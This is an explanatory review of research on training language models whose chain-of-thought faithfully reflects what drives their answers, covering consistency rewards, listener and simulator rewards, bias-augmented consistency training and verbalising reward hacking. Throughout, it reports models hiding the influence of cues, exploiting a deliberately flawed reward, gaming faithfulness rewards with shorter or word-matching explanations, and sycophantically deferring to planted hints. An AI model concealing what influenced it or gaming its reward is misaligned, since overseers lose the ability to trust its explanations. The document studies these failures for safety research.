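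The bonus has its worst effect on questions that the model cannot answer. If all four outputs are wrong and two are consistent, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The two consistent outputs score above average, so training makes them more likely even though they are wrong. If the reward requires both correctness and consistency, all four outputs receive 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

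It may be reasonable to give some credit for a wrong answer that follows from the model's explanation. A reader can then check the reasoning that led to the error, but can't tell how the model reached its answer if the reasoning supports a different one. If the reasoning reaches the right answer but the model states another, training for consistency may also correct the stated answer. But the model could also earn the credit by changing sound reasoning to fit the wrong answer.

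### Mixed results from a consistency bonus

*CORA* tested a bonus of this kind on models that handle images and text. The researchers first trained the models with rewards for format and correct answers. Inconsistency between reasoning and answer persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, so changing the answer to fit the reasoning would often have made it wrong.

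CORA adds a reward from a small classifier that estimates the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. The classifier matched labels from the judge model, GPT-5, on 87% of test items overall but only 81% of mathematics items, where it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent outputs.

The researchers also changed how GRPO combines the rewards. GRPO normally adds them, then divides each output's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the group of four wrong answers above, this turns the differences into +1 and −1, so a bonus of 0.05 would give the same result as 0.5. Even a small consistency bonus can therefore dominate the training signal late in training, when most groups contain only right answers or only wrong ones.

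CORA avoids this by normalising the two rewards separately and adding them with fixed weights. With a weight of 1 for the task and 0.5 for consistency, the consistent wrong outputs in the example would still be reinforced, but at +0.5 instead of +1.

The table compares the three ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Test set | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, summed rewards | Accuracy, CORA | Inconsistent, answer reward only | Inconsistent, summed rewards | Inconsistent, CORA |
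|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8% | 76.1% | 78.2% | 8.1% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% | 14.1% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 16.3% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Simply summing the rewards almost eliminated inconsistency on three of the five test sets, but accuracy was lower than with CORA on all five. On three of the five, accuracy was also lower than with no consistency reward.

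CORA's gains varied with the model and the task. Across four models and five test sets, accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and inconsistency fell in 17. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, became both less accurate and less consistent on MathVision. On PuzzleVQA its accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, but almost all of its outputs remained inconsistent, so better agreement between reasoning and answer can hardly explain the gain. The CORA researchers suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which gives a consistency reward little to improve.

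The researchers also sorted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs into the same four groups as in the worked example:

| Output | MathVision, answer reward only | MathVision, CORA | PuzzleVQA, answer reward only | PuzzleVQA, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 9.1% | 15.5% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Right but inconsistent | 1.5% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong but consistent | 30.2% | 53.8% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
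| Wrong and inconsistent | 59.2% | 29.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

On PuzzleVQA, most of the change was an improvement, with more right answers getting explanations that supported them. On MathVision, the largest increase was in wrong answers with consistent explanations. CORA reduced the share of wrong answers there that were inconsistent from two thirds to about 36%, but a consistent answer was no more likely to be right than before (22%, compared with 23%). A user who relied on inconsistency to spot errors would therefore have caught far fewer.

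The MathVision breakdown implies that 61% of outputs were inconsistent without CORA, while the main results give 15.8%. The breakdown probably includes outputs with no readable answer, which the main results may leave out. If so, some of the new consistent errors are outputs that previously had no usable answer.

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of the classifier did not solve the problem. On CVBench, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%, and consistent wrong answers rose from 19.0% to 22.1% of outputs.

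### Requiring both

Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained an image-and-text model on questions about counting, geometry and the positions of objects. When they rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose during training but the reasoning agreed with the answer less often. They then gave credit only when the answer was correct and a judge model found the reasoning consistent with it, and this agreement no longer declined.

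This reward caused problems when they combined it with training designed to make the model resist misleading text. In 40% of cases, they added a caption or the opening of a chain of thought, and half of these additions were wrong. This was meant to teach the model to check the text against the image. With the stricter reward, the model learned to copy the text instead, and training became unstable.

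In one test, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The picture showed carrot sticks, but they were labelled as celery in a misleading caption. A model trained with the added text but without the consistency requirement wrote its own description of the picture and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks", so its explanation fully supported a wrong answer.

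Zhao and colleagues suggest that copying a correct caption was an easy way to be both right and consistent. Rewarding only answers that are both can make copying the better strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that looks at the picture answers correctly 70% of the time, but its reasoning is consistent in only 60% of those cases. Copying the caption is right 50% of the time and always consistent. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 for looking and 0.5 for copying. If the reasoning must also be consistent, the average for looking falls to 0.42, while copying stays at 0.5.

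The same study found that inconsistency sometimes kept a model's answer correct. When the researchers began a model's chain of thought with a false statement, some models carried on with the faulty reasoning but still chose the right option. The models that best resisted misleading text were also the least consistent. Penalising inconsistency could train these models to choose the wrong option whenever their reasoning points to it.

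These problems may depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that closed models from OpenAI and Google were more consistent and harder to mislead. They think the open model they trained could not reliably tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. They also warn that results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

### Reasoning that other models can follow

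A reward can also test whether partial reasoning leads other models to the same answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REMUL, in which one model (the speaker) writes a chain of thought and an answer. Three other models (the listeners) each receive the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain of thought and finish the reasoning themselves. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

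Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in several ways and tested it on four sets of reasoning problems. Two of their tests concern faithfulness. In one, the prompt includes a hint, and the score is how often the model mentions the hint when the hint has changed its answer. In the other, the model must answer after only part of its chain of thought. Here, a score near 1 means the model needed nearly all of its reasoning to answer correctly, and a score near 0 means it needed almost none. The table averages each measure over the four sets.

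| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint | Reliance on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 |
| Reward for matching listeners | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 |
| Reward for mentioning the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 |

Each reward improved its own target but made the other worse. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards was less accurate and mentioned the hint less often than a model with no training. During that training, the listener part of the reward rose while the correctness part stayed flat.

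The weights may be partly responsible. The paper describes the two rewards as equal, but its published formula gives a speaker up to 9 points from listeners (three models at three cuts) and only 3 for a correct answer. A wrong answer that every listener reproduces would therefore earn three times as much as a right answer that none reproduces. Under the 0.5 bonus, the right answer would earn more. If the experiment used the published formula, it does not show that every combination of the two rewards would fail.

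REMUL trains for the two goals separately, first using reinforcement learning to reward matching, then fine-tuning the model on correct answers but not on the text of the reasoning. This recovered the lost accuracy and kept more than half of the gain on both tests of faithfulness. A second model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, showed similar gains in accuracy and in how often it mentioned the hint.

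Training the model to mention the hint produced the highest score on that test, but made its answers less accurate and less reliant on its reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that this training treated only one symptom. Their own reward did better because its effects carried over to tests the model had not been trained on.

The listener reward is still an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Listeners see the question as well as the reasoning, so on an easy question they may agree with the speaker whatever reasoning it gave. The method also made chains of thought more direct. On one set of problems, the average number of phrases such as "Wait" fell from 4.37 to 3.70. Sivakumaran and colleagues treat this as an improvement because the reasoning is easier to follow. But if a model changed course while solving a problem, an account that leaves this out is less faithful.

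### Consistent at every step

A chain of thought has several steps, and comparing only its conclusion with the answer can miss a step that does not follow from the one before. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study models that drive cars and explain their decisions. Each explanation describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it, and the model then plots a path.

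Their measure checks five links: from the camera view to the description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the manoeuvre, and from both the manoeuvre and the justification to the path. Each link scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if not:

trace consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single broken link makes the total 0. In training, a learned critic called Pinocchio estimates whether the links hold and supplies the reward.

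Foutter and colleagues call trace consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They define a faithful explanation as one that the model uses to make its decision. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in such an explanation would make the car's path turn right. A model could write five consistent links and still compute the path directly from the camera view.

The claim that it is necessary is less secure. The proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before, which may not be true when a model misperceives something, as in the dog example. A car that mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow, and drives on because it believes the road is clear, can report that belief faithfully even though the first step, from the scene to the belief, does not follow.

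Foutter and colleagues report that training with the critic improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that aligns reasoning with actions, and by 18% over training on driving error alone. Their model was also 1.6 times as responsive as an existing model to artificial changes in rare scenes. The responsiveness result is more useful evidence, because a model that ignored its own descriptions would not be expected to respond better to these changes.

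Consistency and responsiveness do not always improve together. In *Can MLLMs Reason about Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used explanations written by larger models to train models to judge whether an image would persuade people of a message. The trained models' explanations agreed better with their decisions and with the images, but there was a trade-off in how much the decisions changed when the researchers edited the visual evidence their explanations cited.

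### Making the answer depend on the explanation

Earlier researchers tried to close this gap by training models to use their explanations. SCOTT, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a small student model on explanations from a larger teacher. The teacher chooses words that are more probable given the correct answer than given a wrong one, the same comparison as in Zhao and Daumé's first formula. The student is also trained on explanations for wrong answers and must give the wrong answer that each explanation supports, so it cannot succeed by answering from the question alone.

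FRODO (Paul et al., 2024) uses two small models. One learns to prefer correct reasoning steps to faulty ones, and the other learns to answer from those steps and to change its answer when they change. The SCOTT and FRODO papers both reported more faithful explanations than ordinary fine-tuning produced. Wang and colleagues also found that correcting a SCOTT student's explanations improved its answers more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, because the SCOTT student's answers depended more on its explanations.

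When a model's answer depends on its explanation, errors in the explanation do more harm. A model that always follows its explanation will answer "celery" if the explanation supports celery, even when that is wrong, so this training needs a separate way to make the explanations correct.

Dependence also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete. If the lender that decides by postcode had to write an explanation first and decide from that text alone, it could read the postcode, write that the applicant's income looks unstable, and reject the application because of what it wrote. Editing the explanation would change the decision, so the model would pass a test of dependence. But the explanation would not mention the postcode, which would still be the reason for the rejection.

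## Rewarding explanations that match the model's behaviour

The lender that writes about income but decides by postcode can pass any check based only on its explanations and decisions. A developer could catch it by changing only the postcode on an application. If the decision changes and the explanation still cites only income, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the decision. This test doesn't need a judge to decide whether two texts contradict each other, because it uses the model's behaviour as evidence.

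Pres and colleagues treat agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour as a separate class of consistency, which they call meta-level consistency. One output describes the model's behaviour, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", and the rule compares that description with what the model does. Training can change either the description or the behaviour. Most of their rules instead relate two ordinary answers, neither of which is about the other.

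### One training step

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, try to change the description. They illustrate their method with a story in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, not to take credit. A training step then goes like this:

1. Insert a word into the story, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.
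2. Ask the question again. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the word had influence, since nothing else in the prompt changed.
3. Give the model the changed story and its new answer, and sample 16 explanations of that answer.
4. Search each explanation for the inserted word. Finding it counts as a mention.
5. Give the explanation a reward of 1 if influence and mention agree (both present or both absent), and 0 otherwise.

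The model would be rewarded for explaining that secrecy fits taking credit better than helping, but not for praising Jordan's generosity after answering "to take credit". If the inserted word hadn't changed the answer, only explanations that didn't mention the word would be rewarded.

Training uses GRPO. If 4 of the 16 explanations of a story correctly mention "secretly", training makes those four more likely, but if none does, the model learns nothing from that story.

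The researchers inserted either a single adverb or adjective, or someone's opinion favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." For the single words, grammatical rules determined the position, and a language model chose a natural-sounding option from several candidates. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on questions about social situations and on premise-and-hypothesis data. They turned off random sampling when collecting answers, so that chance would explain few of the changes, and kept trying insertions until half of them changed the model's answer. Each model needed its own dataset, because a word that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

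### Scoring the match

The reward applies to one explanation at a time. To score a whole dataset, Cheah and colleagues use Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention:

Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of insertions that were influential and mentioned, b the number influential but not mentioned, c the number mentioned but not influential, and d the number neither influential nor mentioned. The table shows two invented models, each tested on 100 insertions.

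| | a | b | c | d | Agreement | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 65% | 0.03 |
| Model 2 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 64 | 86% | 0.66 |

Model 1 mentions 17% of the influential insertions and 14% of the others, so a mention is almost no evidence that an insertion was influential, even though the model's 65% agreement looks respectable. Model 2 mentions 73% of the influential insertions and 9% of the others.

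A model that never mentioned any insertion would score 70% on agreement, higher than Model 1, although its explanations would be useless for this purpose. This is why the researchers balanced their data. When half of the insertions are influential, a model that never mentions any insertion gets only half of the available reward.

### Knowing and telling

Cheah and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, training each model to answer "yes" or "no" correctly when asked whether an insertion would change its answer. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted random words and from about zero to 0.592 for inserted opinions. (These figures come from the paper's tables. For opinions, its text repeats the reinforcement learning results instead, apparently by mistake.) On datasets the model had not trained on, the correlations were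 only 0.115 and 0.132.

Although the fine-tuned models could answer direct questions about the word's influence, they did not use this ability when explaining their answers. They often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The table gives Phi-CCT for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion. The "new datasets" contain general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning and questions about whether statements make sense.

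| Model | Insertion | Before | After | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The method generalises well to new datasets for Qwen3-8B with opinions and partly for Llama, but the scores for random words on new datasets are close to zero. The paper's conclusion that the method generalises well is therefore broader than these results support.

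Opinions may be easier because they come from a short list of templates and always favour a wrong answer. A model that usually answers correctly could do quite well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's, without any insight into how it decided. Random words don't allow this shortcut, which may be why training on them carried over so poorly.

Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was weak, and the paper's text and results table differ on where it occurred. According to the text, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, which the researchers take as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In the table, 0.178 is the score for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on random words. The table gives 0.057 for the case described in the text, compared with 0.038 before training. If the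 table is right, there is little evidence of an abstract rule. Neither the text nor the table shows the effect for Qwen3-8B.

### Checks for gamed rewards

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model might earn the reward that have little to do with honest explanation. One is copying large parts of the prompt, so that the inserted word is bound to appear. They measured the share of an explanation's words that also appeared in the prompt, and found no significant increase among correct mentions. The other is saying as little as possible to avoid mentioning the wrong thing. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers call this a "risk-averse" strategy, and acknowledge that it may leave out context a person overseeing the model would need.

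Neither check tests whether an explanation containing the word explains the model's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B first answers that a man riding a bicycle is not fixing it, but switches to "maybe" after the prompt adds that a colleague favours that answer. In its explanation, the trained model writes that the description gives no information about repairs, and ends by calling the colleague's answer correct. The explanation earns the full reward because it mentions the colleague, even though it doesn't state that the colleague's view changed the model's answer.

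In another example, the reward does not penalise a contradiction. Qwen3-8B answered yes when asked whether the poet Rumi's work was serialised in a magazine. When "early" was inserted before "work", it answered no, explaining that Rumi's early work dates from the 13th century and that people passed it on orally and in manuscripts. This explanation conflicts with the first one, and it does not account for the change of answer because it applies equally to the original question. It still earns the full reward because it contains the word "early".

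The word search can also miss a real mention. When the inserted word was "smilingly", an untrained model explained that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", and the search counted this as no mention. Training on this reward encourages a model to repeat the exact word, which is not quite the same as disclosing what influenced it.

### Disclosure or less influence

A model could also improve its score by responding to fewer insertions. Suppose Model 1 stops responding to 20 of the 25 influential insertions that it doesn't mention, without changing any of its explanations. Its counts become 5, 5, 10 and 80, which raises agreement from 65% to 85% and Phi-CCT from 0.03 to 0.33.

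Whether this is an improvement depends on the insertion. A model becomes more reliable when it stops deferring to a mistaken teacher, and some methods train for that. But if it stops taking the word "secretly" into account, it understands text less well.

Cheah and colleagues' design removes the direct incentive. Before training began, they recorded which insertions were influential. They kept those labels fixed and trained only the explanations. If inserting the word "secretly" changed the original model's answer, an explanation has to mention that word to earn the reward, whatever the current model would answer.

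But the same weights produce the answers and the explanations, so training on one can alter the other. The researchers did not measure how much the answers changed, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. It is also unclear whether the final scores use the trained model's current decisions, as described in the method section, or the original ones, as described in the limitations section. If they use the original ones, the trained model may be explaining decisions it would no longer make. Either way, the paper does not separate better disclosure from changes in how much the insertions influenced the answers. Reporting how often the insertions changed the answer before and after training would have helped.

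Out-of-date labels may do less harm than one would expect. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained to describe. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the model's changing behaviour, so it is still important to measure the drift.

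### Testing explanations on a reader

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, base the reward on whether a reader can use a model's reasoning to predict its answer to another question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used this test, called counterfactual simulatability, for measurement. Unlike searching for a word, it checks whether a reader learns anything from the reasoning.

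The researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as the user's opinion, a named professor's view or a fake note marking one option as correct. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought to say openly how the cue affected the answer, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The process repeats for up to six rounds.

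In one example, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband was saving. The user thinks this was acceptable, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agrees. Before training, the model described the act as minor in its reasoning and did not acknowledge that the user's view had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally call such an act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer stayed the same, but a reader could now tell that it depended on the user's view.

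The chain of thought comes before the answer, so training may have changed how the model decides as well as what it reports. The model learned from rewritten examples that state the influence explicitly, and it may have picked up their tidy sequence, an independent judgement followed by deference, as a way of writing. The simulator's predictions don't show whether the model decided in that order, because the simulator only has to predict the other answer.

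Hase and Potts measure success by how well the simulator detects influence:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If a mention counted as detection, Model 1 in the invented example would have a G-mean of 38% and Model 2 would have 82%. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by at least 31 percentage points on each of four question sets. On premise-and-hypothesis questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw the answers without the reasoning hardly improved, which is good evidence that the change was in the reasoning.

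The ability carried over to cues not used in training. The G-mean of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B on these cues rose from 35% to 70%. In one comparison, training this model produced a gain of about 36 points, while only telling it how the test worked produced about 11. So the model could already report some of these influences when told that its reports would be checked.

Hase and Potts deal with the problem of falling influence more directly than Cheah and colleagues. They give reasoning five times the weight in training if the simulator would have predicted wrongly without it. Most of these cases involve a cue that changed the answer, so the extra weight encourages the model both to disclose the influence and to remain influenced. A larger weight can increase the influence of cues, while a smaller one can reduce it and still improve detection. They chose five because it kept the rate of influence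 roughly constant in sufficiently large models. Their gains are therefore mostly in disclosure, and the model is no better at resisting a bad cue. When asked about gravity, the trained gpt-oss-120b works out the correct answer, observes that a planted note favouring another option "seems wrong physically", and gives the note's answer anyway.

### Where the gains run out

Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied counterfactuals, in which a language model reverses the question, strengthens the evidence or asks about something else. The gains were only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets, one about everyday moral dilemmas and one about law, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to guess, not because its reasoning became more informative. There was no gain on a general-knowledge test.

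A further experiment suggests why. The researchers moved the cue from the question that the model explains to the question that the simulator has to predict, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It guessed, and might discuss a planted note when the actual cue was a professor's opinion. A model can learn to disclose the influence of a cue it has seen, but no explanation of reasonable length can cover every change that somebody might make later, which limits how well explanations can support predictions.

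Cues against an option were hard too, even when they were visible. With notes marking an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B-A22B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, whereas it rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. Training on cues did not improve performance on the varied counterfactuals, or vice versa. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than to explain themselves faithfully in general.

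Some of the answer changes attributed to a cue may be due to chance. When gpt-oss-120b answered the same question twice without a cue, its answers differed 4% of the time, while the cues reserved for testing changed its answer 16% of the time on average. Asking the model to attribute all of those changes to the cue would sometimes require it to give a false reason.

### Admitting to a shortcut

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted models to keep disclosing cues even when later training rewards them for following cues. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, comes before reinforcement learning:

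1. Find questions on which a cue changes the model's answer but its chain of thought doesn't say so.
2. Take the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue, and have a stronger model make small edits so that it acknowledges the cue and ends in the cued answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited reasoning, along with examples in which the cue made no difference.

They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of cue, then used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. It paid for the wrong answer that a cue pointed to, across seven kinds of cue. Their main measure was the share of responses that followed a cue without admitting it:

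undetected rate = (1 − share of influenced answers that admit it) × share of answers influenced

The table covers the five kinds of cue left out of fine-tuning. "Ignoring cues" is a comparison method that trains the model to answer as if the cue were absent.

| Preparation | Admitted, before reinforcement learning | Admitted, after | Undetected, before | Undetected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
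| Ignoring cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time. The undetected rate stayed at 6% after verbalisation fine-tuning because the model's explanations mentioned its use of the cues in almost every case, not because it followed them less often.

Before reinforcement learning, ignoring cues gave the lowest undetected rate. Teaching a model to disclose an influence matters more if later training is likely to bring that influence back. This experiment made that almost certain, because 90% of its reinforcement learning examples rewarded a wrong answer. Ordinary rewards also have flaws, but models gain less from exploiting them, so the contrast may be smaller in practice.

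Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 73% to 70% after verbalisation fine-tuning and to about 63% after reinforcement learning. The model that skipped the fine-tuning ended at 65%, so the flawed reward caused most of the loss.

Hase and Potts report that their method raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their method also discourages false admissions, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison appears to leave out the reinforcement learning stage, during which Turpin and colleagues saw admissions rise from 43% to 94%, so it probably understates how well verbalisation fine-tuning can work in its intended use.

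### Explaining what happens inside

All of these rewards infer influence from a model's answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also used measurements from inside the model, in the form of the numbers, called activations, that it computes as it reads. They trained models to answer three types of question:

- What does a feature represent? A feature is a pattern in the activations. If one is strongest on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct description might be "city names".
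- What would happen if part of the computation changed? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changes and to what.
- What would happen without part of the input? They remove a hint from a multiple-choice question and record whether the answer changes.

Each measurement becomes a training example for a model called the explainer. The researchers tested for what they call privileged access, meaning that a model explains itself better than other models explain it. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the same model described its features better than other models did, including the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. It also matched a simpler method, looking up the most similar known feature, with only 0.8% as much training data. With hints, Qwen models were better explainers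 overall, but Qwen and Llama each still explained itself better than it explained the other.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that the usual tests of faithfulness compare only outputs. The first two types of question partly answer this objection, because a text that merely sounds right would not predict the effect of replacing particular activations. The answers treated as correct are still imperfect. Automated methods produce the feature descriptions by summarising the text on which a feature is most active, and this summary is another approximation.

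Li and colleagues also keep the target model fixed and train only the explainer, so a model cannot score well by changing its behaviour. The explainer starts as a copy of the target, but training alters its weights, so the two are no longer the same model. Li and colleagues accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. A developer could use the explainer to study a fixed model, but a user who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer wants an account from the chatbot itself. That user would also learn little from being told that one feature represents city names.

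### What inserting a word cannot test

Cheah and colleagues count a word as influential only if it changes the answer. Suppose "secretly" lowers the probability of "to be helpful" from 95% to 55%. The answer stays the same, so the reward penalises an explanation that truthfully mentions the word.

The same thing happens when two reasons are each sufficient. If a lender would reject an applicant for a bad postcode or for a low income, and the applicant has both, changing only one will not change the decision. An explanation that correctly cites either the postcode or the income would therefore lose the reward.

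When an inserted word changes the model's answer, we know that the word mattered but not why. "Secretly" might suggest to the model that Jordan was hiding something. But the method also produced phrases such as "in an tutorially organized fashion", and a model might change its answer because the sentence has become hard to read. In that case, training the model to cite "tutorially" as a reason would teach it to invent reasons.

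The test also cannot check general claims. If a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can, inserting a word into the question would not reveal the error, but asking whether penguins can fly might.

The test also covers only what the researchers chose to insert. As Cheah and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what led the model to its answer about the original story. A lending model trained this way could learn to disclose the influence of every inserted adverb or teacher's opinion and still reject applicants because of their postcodes without saying so.

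## Training the model to ignore irrelevant changes

A developer can make a model's explanations less misleading by training the model so that a hidden influence stops affecting its answers. For example, if a lender's decisions stop depending on postcodes, an explanation that doesn't mention postcodes no longer leaves out a cause. Rewarding the model for disclosing an influence changes the explanation but leaves the influence in place.

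Most research on this approach concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pres and colleagues describe it as a failure of invariance, because the model's answer changes with the user's opinion even though the question stays the same. They note that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

### Copying the unbiased response

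Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 how an oil spill affects plants. It reasoned that spills usually reduce the available nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued that oil can break down and increase nutrients, without mentioning that the prompt had influenced it. Their method, BCT, trains the model to give its original response to both prompts:

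1. Ask the question without any bias, and record the model's chain of thought and answer.
2. Add text to the prompt that favours one of the options, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the biased prompt.

The training minimises this quantity:

BCT loss = −Σ log P(next token of the recorded response | biased prompt, earlier tokens of that response)

This training doesn't require correct answers, so the model also learns to repeat the mistakes it makes on unbiased questions. GPT-3.5 answered 62.9% of the unbiased test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than a third of the responses it learned to copy were wrong.

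The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 of these examples, half of them without a chain of thought, along with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only bias in training was a user suggesting an answer. A control model had the same amount of further training on its own responses, but with unbiased prompts. They then tested both models on new questions with nine kinds of bias, always towards a wrong answer:

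biased reasoning rate = share choosing the favoured answer with the bias − share choosing it without

For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

| Bias | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must justify a wrong answer already given in its name | 33% | 32% | 25% |
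| An earlier example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| A bet's outcome conflicts with whether it was worth making | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the two answers being compared | 51% | 48% | 49% |
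| **Average of the eight untrained biases** | **43%** | **38%** | **27%** |

The control accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point drop in the average, so most of the improvement came from pairing biased prompts with unbiased responses. Training on many paraphrases of the suggestion also helped, reducing untrained biases by 37%, compared with 20% when the researchers used a single version.

The two weakest results, for written arguments and answer order, suggest that the model learned to ignore text that pushes it towards a particular option. Chua and colleagues think most of the biases work this way, while a written argument can lead the model to copy faulty reasoning. Answer order involves no biasing text to ignore. It also leaves no unbiased prompt to copy from, because the answers have to appear in some order.

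### What happened to the explanations

The training reduced a kind of faulty reasoning that is hard to catch by reading. One question asked what was most likely to strengthen economic growth. When GPT-3.5 was biased towards a wrong option, it generated the argument that a falling stock of capital goods can mean that businesses are investing in more efficient technology. The reasoning supports the answer and doesn't contradict itself, so a check that compares the reasoning with the answer would not flag it. Chua and colleagues found coherent biased reasoning in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to a set of exam questions, and in 15.1% after BCT.

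After BCT, the user's suggestion swayed far fewer of GPT-3.5's answers, but the model did not become more open about the biases that still affected it. In 1,040 responses that followed a bias, models mentioned only two of the biases, and rarely. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the responses that followed it before BCT, and in none after.

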